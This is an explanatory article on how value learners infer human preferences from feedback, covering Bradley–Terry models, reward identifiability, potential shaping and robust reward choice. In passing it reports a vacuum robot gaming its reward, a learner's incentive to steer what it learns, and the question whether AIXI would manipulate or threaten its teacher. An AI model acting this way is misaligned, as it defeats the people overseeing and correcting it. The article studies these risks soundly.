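# Learning human values from feedback with bounded computable learners

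## What is a value learner, and what does it mean for one to be bounded?

A value learner is a computer program that starts without a fixed goal, infers what a person wants from evidence about that person, and acts on the inference. The evidence, called feedback, may be an answer to a question, a rating, a correction or ordinary behaviour. A value learner is bounded when it must work within a limit on running time. AI researchers study value learners as one way to build systems whose goals match those of the people they serve. The theory draws on economics, statistics and the mathematics of computation.

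For example, a household assistant might have to learn how much one person values three drinks. Tea is worth 2 to this person, coffee 1 and water 0, but the assistant does not know these numbers. It can ask questions such as "tea or coffee?", and it serves a drink every day.

### Why infer a goal instead of writing it down?

Most programs that pursue a goal get it from a programmer. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The program searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that yields a large total reward over time.

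Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up some dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many complex tasks have this difficulty and that the reward function can instead be learned from demonstrations of correct behaviour.

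Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem of recovering a reward function from the behaviour of someone who already acts on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for this task, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what animals and other natural systems are optimising. They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, an ambiguity that has remained a problem for the field.

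Learning a person's goals can be more useful than copying their behavior because goals carry over to new places where habits may not. Someone's routine with their own kettle is little help in a hotel room without one, but it still helps to know that they prefer tea. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that knows what people care about could do better by their own standards than they would have done themselves.

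The term "value learner" comes from Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*, which considers hypothetical agents far more intelligent than people. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner of that kind would often have goals that conflict with ours, since it seeks reward and we do not. Dewey's alternative was an agent with a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a whole course of events instead of to single steps. Summed reward is a special case of a utility function, and it cannot express some preferences. Suppose a person wants the same drink all week and does not mind which. A week of tea and a week of coffee are then equally good, so a reward that depends only on the drink must score tea and coffee equally, and a mixed week scores just as high. Adding yesterday's drink to the state would fix this example, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves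 that for some tasks no reward function over the given states can express the task.

Dewey's agent chooses its next action $a$ by the rule

$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete course of events, including everything that has happened so far, and $P(h \mid \text{past}, a)$ is the probability of $h$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and chooses its later actions by the same rule. The inner sum averages the scores that the candidate utility functions $U$ assign to $h$, weighting each candidate by $P(U \mid h)$, its probability given all the evidence in $h$.

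The weights depend on the evidence at the end of the imagined future, so the agent can see a benefit in asking a question before it acts. But this dependence may also give an agent of this general kind a reason to steer what it learns, a problem Armstrong (2015) took up in *Motivated Value Selection*.

Dewey's definition requires the designers to specify what counts as evidence about the utility function, so part of the goal is still written by hand, in $P(U \mid h)$. One reader of Shah's essay objected that a program cannot infer values from data until someone has specified how to interpret the data, and that people will get this specification wrong just as they get reward functions wrong. Shah agreed with most of this, and thought that learning a complete human utility function was probably the wrong aim. Inference may still be better than writing the whole goal down, since a rule for interpreting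 answers may be easier to get right than a list of everything a person values. But any guarantee for a value learner depends on that rule.

### Feedback and what it implies

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of explicit feedback. The table also includes the off switch, and its last column shows what each signal would imply if the person never made mistakes.

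| Feedback | Example | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "Tea rather than coffee." | Tea is worth at least as much as coffee |
| Rating | "Tea: nine out of ten." | A score for tea on the person's own scale |
| Demonstration | The person makes tea | Tea is worth at least as much as anything else they could have made |
| Correction | The person swaps the coffee on the tray for tea | The changed tray is at least as good as the original |
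| Description | "Hot drinks are good." | A value for everything with that feature |
| Descriptive preference | "Hot drinks rather than cold ones." | A ranking of two features |
| Switching off | The person stops the assistant as it pours water | No drink is at least as good as water |

Metz and colleagues trained simulated robots and vehicles in ten environments using their six kinds of feedback. When the feedback had no errors, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in one swimming task. A program generated all the feedback, so the experiment measures how much a machine can learn from it but not how well people would give it.

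Most of these signals have a common structure. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each one as a choice from a set of options. The learner translates these options into courses of behaviour that it can score. Someone who presses the off switch, for example, has chosen "stop here" over "carry on". The translation is riskier when nobody has listed the options. If someone makes tea because the cupboard contained only tea, their choice reveals nothing about whether they like coffee, but an assistant that assumes coffee was available will mistake the choice for evidence that they prefer tea.

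People also make mistakes, so the learner needs a planner: a map from a person's reward function to their behaviour, errors included. The commonest assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational. They choose option $c$ with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

where the sum covers all the options and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always take the best option. With only two options, the chance of choosing one of them depends on nothing but $\beta$ and the difference in value, and this special case is the Bradley–Terry model. These formulas remain in everyday use: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies them to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops alike. They are convenient, and certainly too simple.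 As Skalse remarks, a full account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

### One answer about tea

Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of person. Candidate A values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. Candidate B values coffee at 2, tea at 1 and water at 0. These two candidates make up its hypothesis class, the set of possibilities it can represent. Its prior, the weight it gives each candidate before seeing any evidence, is one half, and it assumes $\beta = 1$.

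The assistant asks "tea or coffee?" and the person says tea. Under candidate A the probability of that answer is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73, and under candidate B it is about 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(A \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

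This new weight, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next question. Every further "tea" multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e$, about 2.7, and every "coffee" divides them by $e$. Seven answers for tea and three for coffee would leave odds of about 55 to 1. The size of the update also depends on the question. If the assistant had asked "tea or water?", "tea" would have been likely under both candidates (0.88 and 0.73), and the posterior for A would have risen only to 0.55.

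Before the person answered, tea and coffee each had an expected utility of 1.5. After the person says tea, tea has $0.73 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 1 = 1.73$ and coffee has 1.27, so the assistant serves tea. If the person had said coffee, these values would be swapped. Asking first therefore raises expected utility by 0.23, and Dewey's rule includes this gain because it weights the candidates by the evidence that each future will contain.

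Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied this method to inverse reinforcement learning by combining a prior with an expert's observed actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The example is also realizable, meaning that the truth is in the hypothesis class. If the person instead valued water most, the same arithmetic would still divide all the weight between A and B, whatever the person answered.

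### Identification, convergence and regret

The question "Can the assistant learn what the person wants?" can mean several things, and people often cite results about one of them as if they settled the others.

Identification concerns what unlimited feedback would reveal. With unlimited answers, the assistant would know that this person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, and if it also knew that $\beta$ was 1, it could work out that the two differ in value by exactly 1. It could not tell the values 2, 1 and 0 from 12, 11 and 10, because both sets produce the same answers. That ambiguity is harmless, since no choice between drinks depends on it.

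As feedback grows, an estimate can converge to a false value. Suppose that half the time the person is too sleepy to think and accepts whichever drink the assistant names first, which is always tea. They will then say "tea" about 87 per cent of the time. If the assistant can represent any gap in value but doesn't account for sleepiness, its estimate will settle on 1.86 instead of the true gap of 1, and it will become more confident in that estimate as it asks more questions.

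Regret is the value lost compared with the best policy in some stated comparison class. If the comparison is with always serving the best drink, the regret after $T$ days is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U(\text{best drink}) - U(\text{drink served on day } t)\big)$$

Each day of coffee adds 1 to the regret, and each day of water adds 2. Theorists usually ask for regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average daily loss shrinks towards zero. The comparison class matters as much as the amount of regret. If the person would like hot chocolate best but the class contains only tea, coffee and water, an assistant with zero regret can still leave them worse off than hot chocolate would have.

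A value learner can have low regret without identifying a person's values. If the person likes tea best, an assistant that always serves tea has no regret, even if it is wrong about whether they prefer coffee or water. That error matters only if the tea runs out. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, though the algorithm may never recover that function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found a sharper separation when an observer watches someone who is still learning what they like. The observer can learn the best action even where no method guarantees a good estimate of the rewards.

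Identifying a person's true utility function does not guarantee low regret either. An assistant might need to ask a million questions to identify it, and serve water in the meantime. Shah lists acting on a utility function before the estimate has converged as one of the practical problems we overlook when we assume unlimited data and computing power.

### What a program can compute

A program halts if it stops and returns an answer. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested precision and then halt. The posterior of 0.73 and π are both computable.

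A program that never finishes can still approximate some quantities that are not computable. These quantities are called limit computable, or anytime computable, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe such a program as an anytime algorithm. The user can interrupt it at any time and read a preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long is enough. For example, to determine whether some other program halts, one can run that program, answer "no" while it keeps going, and change the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer is eventually right, but while it is "no" the user cannot tell whether it is final.

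Halting is a weak guarantee in practice, because a program that halts may still take billions of years. Computer scientists therefore ask whether it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a household has 50 settings, each either on or off, there are $2^{50}$ possible arrangements, or about $10^{15}$. A program that checks every arrangement takes exponential time, while one that needs $50^3$ steps finishes after 125,000. Bayesian updating has the same problem. It is easy with two candidate utility functions, but 50 items with ten possible values each give $10^{50}$ candidates, far too many to list. Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference over rewards is often intractable, and that researchers use approximations or look for a single best-fitting function.

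### Simplicity, the universal prior and AIXI

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The measure depends somewhat on the programming language. It is also only anytime computable, meaning that one can keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing whether the latest is the shortest.

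Ray Solomonoff turned this idea of simplicity into a prior in the 1960s. The universal prior of a sequence of data is the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with that sequence when the computer runs random coin flips as its program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight, and an explanation that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham's preference for the simplest. However, no program can compute the prior exactly.

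AIXI is Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent that uses this prior. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, discards those that contradict what it has seen, weights the rest by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to the end of its life. In Dewey's rule, the universal prior supplies the probabilities of the futures, and the rewards AIXI receives replace the inner sum over utility functions. AIXI does not infer what anybody wants, because its rewards arrive from outside as numbers. Hutter asks whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter later proved that it is not, although a version that picks a nearly optimal action is.

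### Bounded learners

A bounded learner has to be a good deal more modest than AIXI, and the definition needs some care. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use a standard one from learning theory. Let $n$ be the length of the description of the problem and $T$ the number of rounds. The learner must choose each action in time polynomial in $n$ and $T$, and its regret must satisfy

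$$R_T \le p(n)\, T^{1-\alpha}$$

for some polynomial $p$ and some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss per round of at most $p(n)/T^{\alpha}$. This falls below any chosen level $\varepsilon$ once $T$ reaches $(p(n)/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$, a number of rounds that is itself polynomial in $n$.

Requiring only polynomial running time and regret that grows more slowly than $T$ would still allow learners that are too slow to be practical. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a learner needing $2^n$ steps of computation can delay the work until $2^n$ rounds have passed, when the computation counts as polynomial in $T$. With 50 household settings and one round a second, the person would wait about 36 million years for the assistant to become useful.

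The limit on running time also makes it harder to assume realizability, which means that the truth lies in the learner's hypothesis class. Leike and Hutter observe that Bayesian agents typically work well only under this assumption, and that it is a weak assumption for AIXI because AIXI's class is so large. A bounded learner cannot search a class of that size and must use a smaller one. Kosoy and Pathak add that realizability requires a learner more expressive than its environment, and that it fails when the environment contains other agents at least as powerful as the learner. A household assistant with a person in the house may well be in that position.

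## What could unlimited feedback reveal about a person's reward function?

Even if the assistant can ask unlimited questions and has a correct model of how the person answers, it may be unable to tell some reward functions apart, because the person would give the same answers under each of them. The reward function is then only partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions each common kind of feedback leaves indistinguishable. These results apply in the limit of infinite data and don't cover how much data a learner needs in practice.

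### Comparing drinks

The person in the running example values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. After enough questions the assistant knows that they choose tea over coffee with probability 0.731, tea over water with probability 0.881, and coffee over water with probability 0.731. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A over B, the model implies

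$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\big(U(A)-U(B)\big)$$

The left-hand side is 1, 2 and 1 for the three pairs, and since $\beta$ is 1, these are the gaps in value. The answers do not reveal whether a constant has been added to all three values. If the assistant does not know $\beta$, it also cannot determine the scale, because values of 20, 10 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$ produce the same answers. It still learns that the gap between tea and water is twice the gap between coffee and water.

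The missing constant does not affect a choice between drinks, but it can matter if the assistant may also serve nothing. Suppose serving nothing has a value of 0. If the drinks have values of 2, 1 and 0, with tea the highest, the assistant should serve tea. If the values are −1, −2 and −3, the gaps are the same, but the assistant should serve nothing. Asking whether the person prefers tea or nothing would distinguish the two cases.

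Now suppose the person never makes a mistake. They always choose tea over coffee and coffee over water, so the assistant learns only how they rank the drinks. It cannot tell whether tea, coffee and water are worth (2, 1, 0) or (2, 0.1, 0) to them. The difference matters when the assistant must choose between a sure cup of coffee and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of tea and a 60 per cent chance of water. The gamble is worth $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ in both cases. Coffee is better than the gamble if it is worth 1, but worse if it is worth 0.1.

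Noisy answers are therefore more informative than perfect ones, at least under this model. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues note that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

A person who never errs can reveal the same information by choosing between gambles. The assistant could offer a choice between coffee and a gamble that gives tea with probability $q$ and water otherwise, then raise $q$ until the person switches to the gamble. With tea worth 2 and water worth 0, they would switch at 50 per cent if coffee is worth 1, and at 5 per cent if it is worth 0.1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices determine a utility function up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

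In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) doubt that error rates measure how much people care. Almost everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat these as equally large improvements. They also prove that no method that uses only which response won each comparison can always pick the best language model from a set of candidates, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others.

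Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that the comparisons lack, but weaker evidence that the amounts measure true strength of preference, because the training and test data were both stated amounts that nobody had to pay.

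### Potential shaping

Most behaviour consists of many steps, which adds another ambiguity. Someone may take a step because they enjoy it or because of where it leads, and an observer sees the same step either way.

Let $\gamma$ be the discount rate, a number below 1, so that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, with the value 0 in any state where the task ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward $R$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

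$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole course of behaviour that visits states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because the amount gained on entering each state cancels the amount lost on leaving it. Only the starting state remains, and the person cannot change where they started. Every course of behaviour from that state gains or loses the same total, so the best one stays the best.

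For example, let the potential be 5 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The person now gains 4.5 on entering the kitchen and loses 5 on leaving it. If they leave on the next step, the loss is discounted to 4.5, which cancels the gain. If they stay forever, they lose 0.5 at every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 4.5. So we can't tell from watching someone, however long we watch, whether they are indifferent to kitchens or love walking into them and hate walking out.

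Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping to speed up reinforcement learning. It lets a programmer reward progress towards a goal without changing which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. For example, a robot that received a reward of 4.5 for entering the kitchen and no penalty for leaving might walk in and out repeatedly to collect the reward.

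### What behaviour reveals

Optimal behaviour reveals even less than potential shaping would suggest. It shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much. Someone who always picks tea may value the three drinks at (2, 1, 0), at (2, 0, 1) or at (2, 1.9, −100). In general, two reward functions are indistinguishable if they have the same optimal actions in every state. Skalse and colleagues give this condition as a formula. A reward function $R'$ fits the behaviour if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

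$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under the true reward. Here $\Psi(s)$ is the most that the person can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards. Optimal actions must earn all of it, and the others may fall short by any amount.

This result assumes that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. More reward functions also fit if the assistant only sees the states that an optimal person visits, because it never learns what they would do in other states.

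A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more, again because of their mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that fits such a person's behaviour, using a close variant of the model in which people get a bonus for varying their actions. If the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the reward must have the form

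$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. The function $v$ can be anything, and each choice of $v$ gives one reward function that fits. The terms containing $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the possible next states.

With 50 states and four actions, there are 200 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only 150 independent numbers, which leaves 50 rewards free, one for each state. A choice between three drinks has one state and three actions, and its one free number is the added constant described earlier.

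Economists knew of this problem before most machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with establishing it in 2002 for models of how people make a series of choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, where the reward for steps the person never takes is also undetermined. One can always choose a standard representative from the reward functions that fit, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by least squares. This gives an estimator a definite target but doesn't show that the target is the person's actual reward.

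If a person's reward can depend on what happens after an action, their behaviour reveals only the action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose a drinks machine has one button that gives tea half the time and coffee the other half. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 gets an average reward of 1.5 per press. Someone who values tea at 3 and coffee at 0 gets the same average, so both would press the button equally often.

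The table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues. Where there is noise, it assumes that the learner knows $\beta$. If the learner does not know $\beta$, the scale of the reward is also free. In every row, the reward for steps that can never occur is free too.

| Feedback | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Positive rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |
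| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Positive rescaling, potential shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, and possibly others |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole courses | Positive rescaling, and potential shaping with an equal potential in all starting states |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of short stretches | None |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole courses | Potential shaping with an equal potential in all starting states |
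| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action |
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |

Bradley–Terry comparisons of short stretches do so well because the model allows very flexible questions, including whether a single step is better than nothing. Such questions may be hard to ask a real person.

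### When ambiguity is harmless

An assistant does not need the true reward function if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same policy for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues express this condition with two functions. Let $f(R)$ be the feedback that a person with reward $R$ would give, and let $g(R)$ be what the assistant wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. Most of the feedback in the table meets this condition when the assistant only needs an optimal policy for the environment where it collected the feedback. Noiseless comparisons do not meet it when outcomes involve chance, as in the choice between coffee and the gamble.

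Programs often fail to find the best policy, so it matters how the reward function ranks the others, just as a tea drinker's preference between coffee and water matters once the tea runs out. The purpose of the inference also matters. Skalse notes that a learner needs a person's true preferences if it is trying to understand them, but not if it is only imitating the person.

A change of environment can also make harmless ambiguity matter. Suppose the drinks machine has a second button for juice, which is worth 2.2. The mixed button is worth 1.5 whether tea and coffee are worth 2 and 1 or 3 and 0, so juice is better in both cases. Then someone refills the machine, and the mixed button now gives tea 90 per cent of the time. It is worth 1.9 under the first pair of values and 2.7 under the second, so the better button now depends on which pair is correct.

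Skalse and colleagues proved in general that if feedback reveals only the average reward of each action, it places no limit on the average reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. This result depends on the reward being able to vary with an action's outcome. In models where the reward depends only on the state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

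Cao and colleagues proved that observing people in two environments, or with two discount rates, is usually enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if those people share the same reward function. In the kitchen example, a more impatient person might have a discount rate of 0.5. If they gained 4.5 on entering and lost 5 on leaving, a quick visit would be worth $4.5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2$, so they would keep making quick visits. Someone indifferent to kitchens would not. Observing the impatient person can therefore distinguish between two explanations that fit the patient person equally well.

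A second environment does not always help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments are close to this situation, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Changes in the person's behaviour as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the person can reach every state, and their actions lead to varied enough paths.

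### Choosing among the rewards that remain

If the ambiguity matters and no more feedback is available, the assistant must still act. Most methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and act as if it were true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward function that fits and planning for the worst case among them.

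They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. "Tea rather than coffee" rules out every reward function that gives coffee a higher value than tea, and the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$. For each possible decision $x$ and reward function $r$, a loss $L(r,x)$ measures how bad the decision would be if $r$ were the truth. The learner then chooses

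$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

which is the decision with the smallest possible loss in the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use. If it is too large, the learner knows that it needs more feedback.

Suppose the assistant knows that tea is worth 2 and water 0, and has learned from noiseless answers only that coffee's value lies between them. It must again choose between sure coffee and the gamble worth 0.8. Coffee could be worth as little as 0, so choosing it risks a loss of 0.8. Coffee could be worth as much as 2, so choosing the gamble risks a loss of 1.2. Coffee is the robust choice because its worst-case loss is smaller. If the person then says that they prefer coffee to a 25 per cent chance of tea, coffee must be worth at least 0.5, and the worst-case loss from choosing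 it falls to 0.3.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea in a small simulation of a three-lane road, where a person called Alice assigned values to a ball, a square and a triangle. Their algorithm had to estimate how much more Alice valued a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, any difference from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible, so the algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have led to an error of 1.64. The guarantee is weak, because the range includes zero and so doesn't establish which policy Alice preferred. But the learner can measure this uncertainty, which it could not do if it had picked a single reward function.

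The method needs no prior, and for problems of this kind the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Without a prior, though, the method is cautious, because an extremely unlikely reward function counts as much as a plausible one if it is feasible. Because the constraints are hard, one wrong answer can also remove the true reward function from the feasible set.

### Several judges and several objectives

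Many systems learn from more than one person, and some of these people may be careless or even hostile. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each judge $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and assume that the judge prefers A to B with probability

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

A judge with a positive trust value is reliable, one with a value of zero answers at random, and one with a negative value tends to give the opposite of the right answer. A learner that recognises a judge with negative trust can reverse their answers and use them.

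The probability that a judge prefers one option to another depends only on the product of the judge's trust value and the difference in reward, so it stays the same if every reward and every trust value changes sign. Suppose three judges prefer tea to coffee to water and a fourth prefers the reverse. Either the drinks are worth (2, 1, 0) and the fourth judge is hostile, or they are worth (−2, −1, 0) and the other three are. Even unlimited answers can't distinguish these cases, and an assistant that chooses the wrong one will serve the worst drink. Hosseini and colleagues proved that, if the judges' comparisons overlap enough and the largest absolute trust value is 1, the reward is identifiable up to an added constant and this choice of sign.

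Their method breaks the tie by assuming that reliable judges outnumber hostile ones. It initially gives every judge equal weight and favours no particular rewards, so the majority determines the direction of the first update. In simulations, it found the correct sign in all 200 runs with three reliable judges and one hostile judge, and in none of the 200 runs with those numbers reversed. Starting from large random rewards reduced the success rate with three reliable judges and one hostile judge to 36 per cent. A single judge known to be reliable would also settle the sign. The problem is harder with one person whose pattern of errors is unknown, because the learner must separate what that person wants from how they err.

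A person may also say that two options cannot be compared, for example if coffee tastes better but herbal tea is better for sleep. Learning methods usually discard such answers, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as evidence of a conflict between objectives. In its model, ordinary preferences depend on the difference in total value across all objectives, and a person is more likely to answer "incomparable" when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others.

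Drago and colleagues assume that the learner knows how many objectives there are, that value is a linear function of known features, and that the comparisons are varied enough. Unlimited answers then identify the total value of each option. What they reveal about the separate objectives depends on the number:

- With one objective, there is no further ambiguity.
- With two, the learner cannot tell which objective is which, or how strongly they conflict.
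- With three or more, there are also infinitely many ways to divide the total into objectives that would produce the same answers.

The learner can still find the policy that is best for the total. With two objectives, it can also find some sensible compromises between them, though perhaps not all. It cannot determine from the answers alone which of its two objectives is sleep, so it could not follow an instruction to give sleep more weight.

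### When no reward function fits

So far, at least one reward function has always fit the answers. A simple test of this is whether the gaps in reward add up. The Bradley–Terry answers about drinks pass, since the gaps from tea to coffee and from coffee to water are 1 each and add up to the gap from tea to water. Answers pooled from several people may fail the test even when each person is consistent. Suppose one member of a household ranks the drinks tea, coffee, water, another ranks them coffee, water, tea, and a third ranks them water, tea, coffee. Two thirds of the household prefer tea to coffee, two thirds prefer coffee to water, and two thirds prefer water to tea, so no reward function can fit the pooled answers.

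In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how this problem depends on what the learner can distinguish. Reward models for chatbots first turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compute a score from the list, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts people's answers than the true frequencies would, is the sum of two parts. One part comes from giving different responses the same embedding, and the other comes from preferences that no single score can fit.

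If the household's assistant can tell all three drinks apart, the best it can do is score them equally. It then predicts one half where the truth is two thirds, and all of this error is agreement cost. If its embedding records only whether a drink is hot, tea and coffee look the same. The household prefers tea to water a third of the time and coffee to water two thirds of the time, so hot drinks and water appear equally popular, and equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is now zero and the whole error is embedding loss, but the total error is the same as before.

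Dong and colleagues found lower bounds on the two parts of the loss that move in opposite directions as the embedding becomes more detailed. In their experiments, which used synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, an embedding of intermediate size often gave the lowest total loss. With unlimited data and complete freedom in how to compute the score, a more detailed embedding would do no worse, because a learner could ignore the extra detail. The advantage of a smaller embedding must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the score. Neither more data nor a better embedding would help with the household's circle of preferences, because there is no single reward function to find.

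## How much feedback is needed when the model of the person is right?

The easiest case for a value learner is one person whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with $\beta = 1$, and whose true reward function the learner can represent. A program can then estimate the reward function in polynomial time, and we can use statistics to work out how many answers it needs. That number can still be large, and it depends heavily on which questions the program asks.

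### One pair of drinks

Let $\Delta$ be the gap in value between tea and coffee, so that the person says "tea" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Let $y$ be 1 if they say tea and 0 if they say coffee. The log-likelihood of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $y-p$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)$. The size of the second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is the Fisher information in one answer. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from its best value. Information from independent answers adds up, so after $n$ answers the estimate of $\Delta$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and for it to extend no more than 0.1 the assistant needs

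$$n = \frac{(1.96/0.1)^2}{p(1-p)} \approx \frac{384}{p(1-p)}$$

| Gap in value | Chance of "tea" | Information per answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,540 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1,950 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 3,660 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 58,000 |
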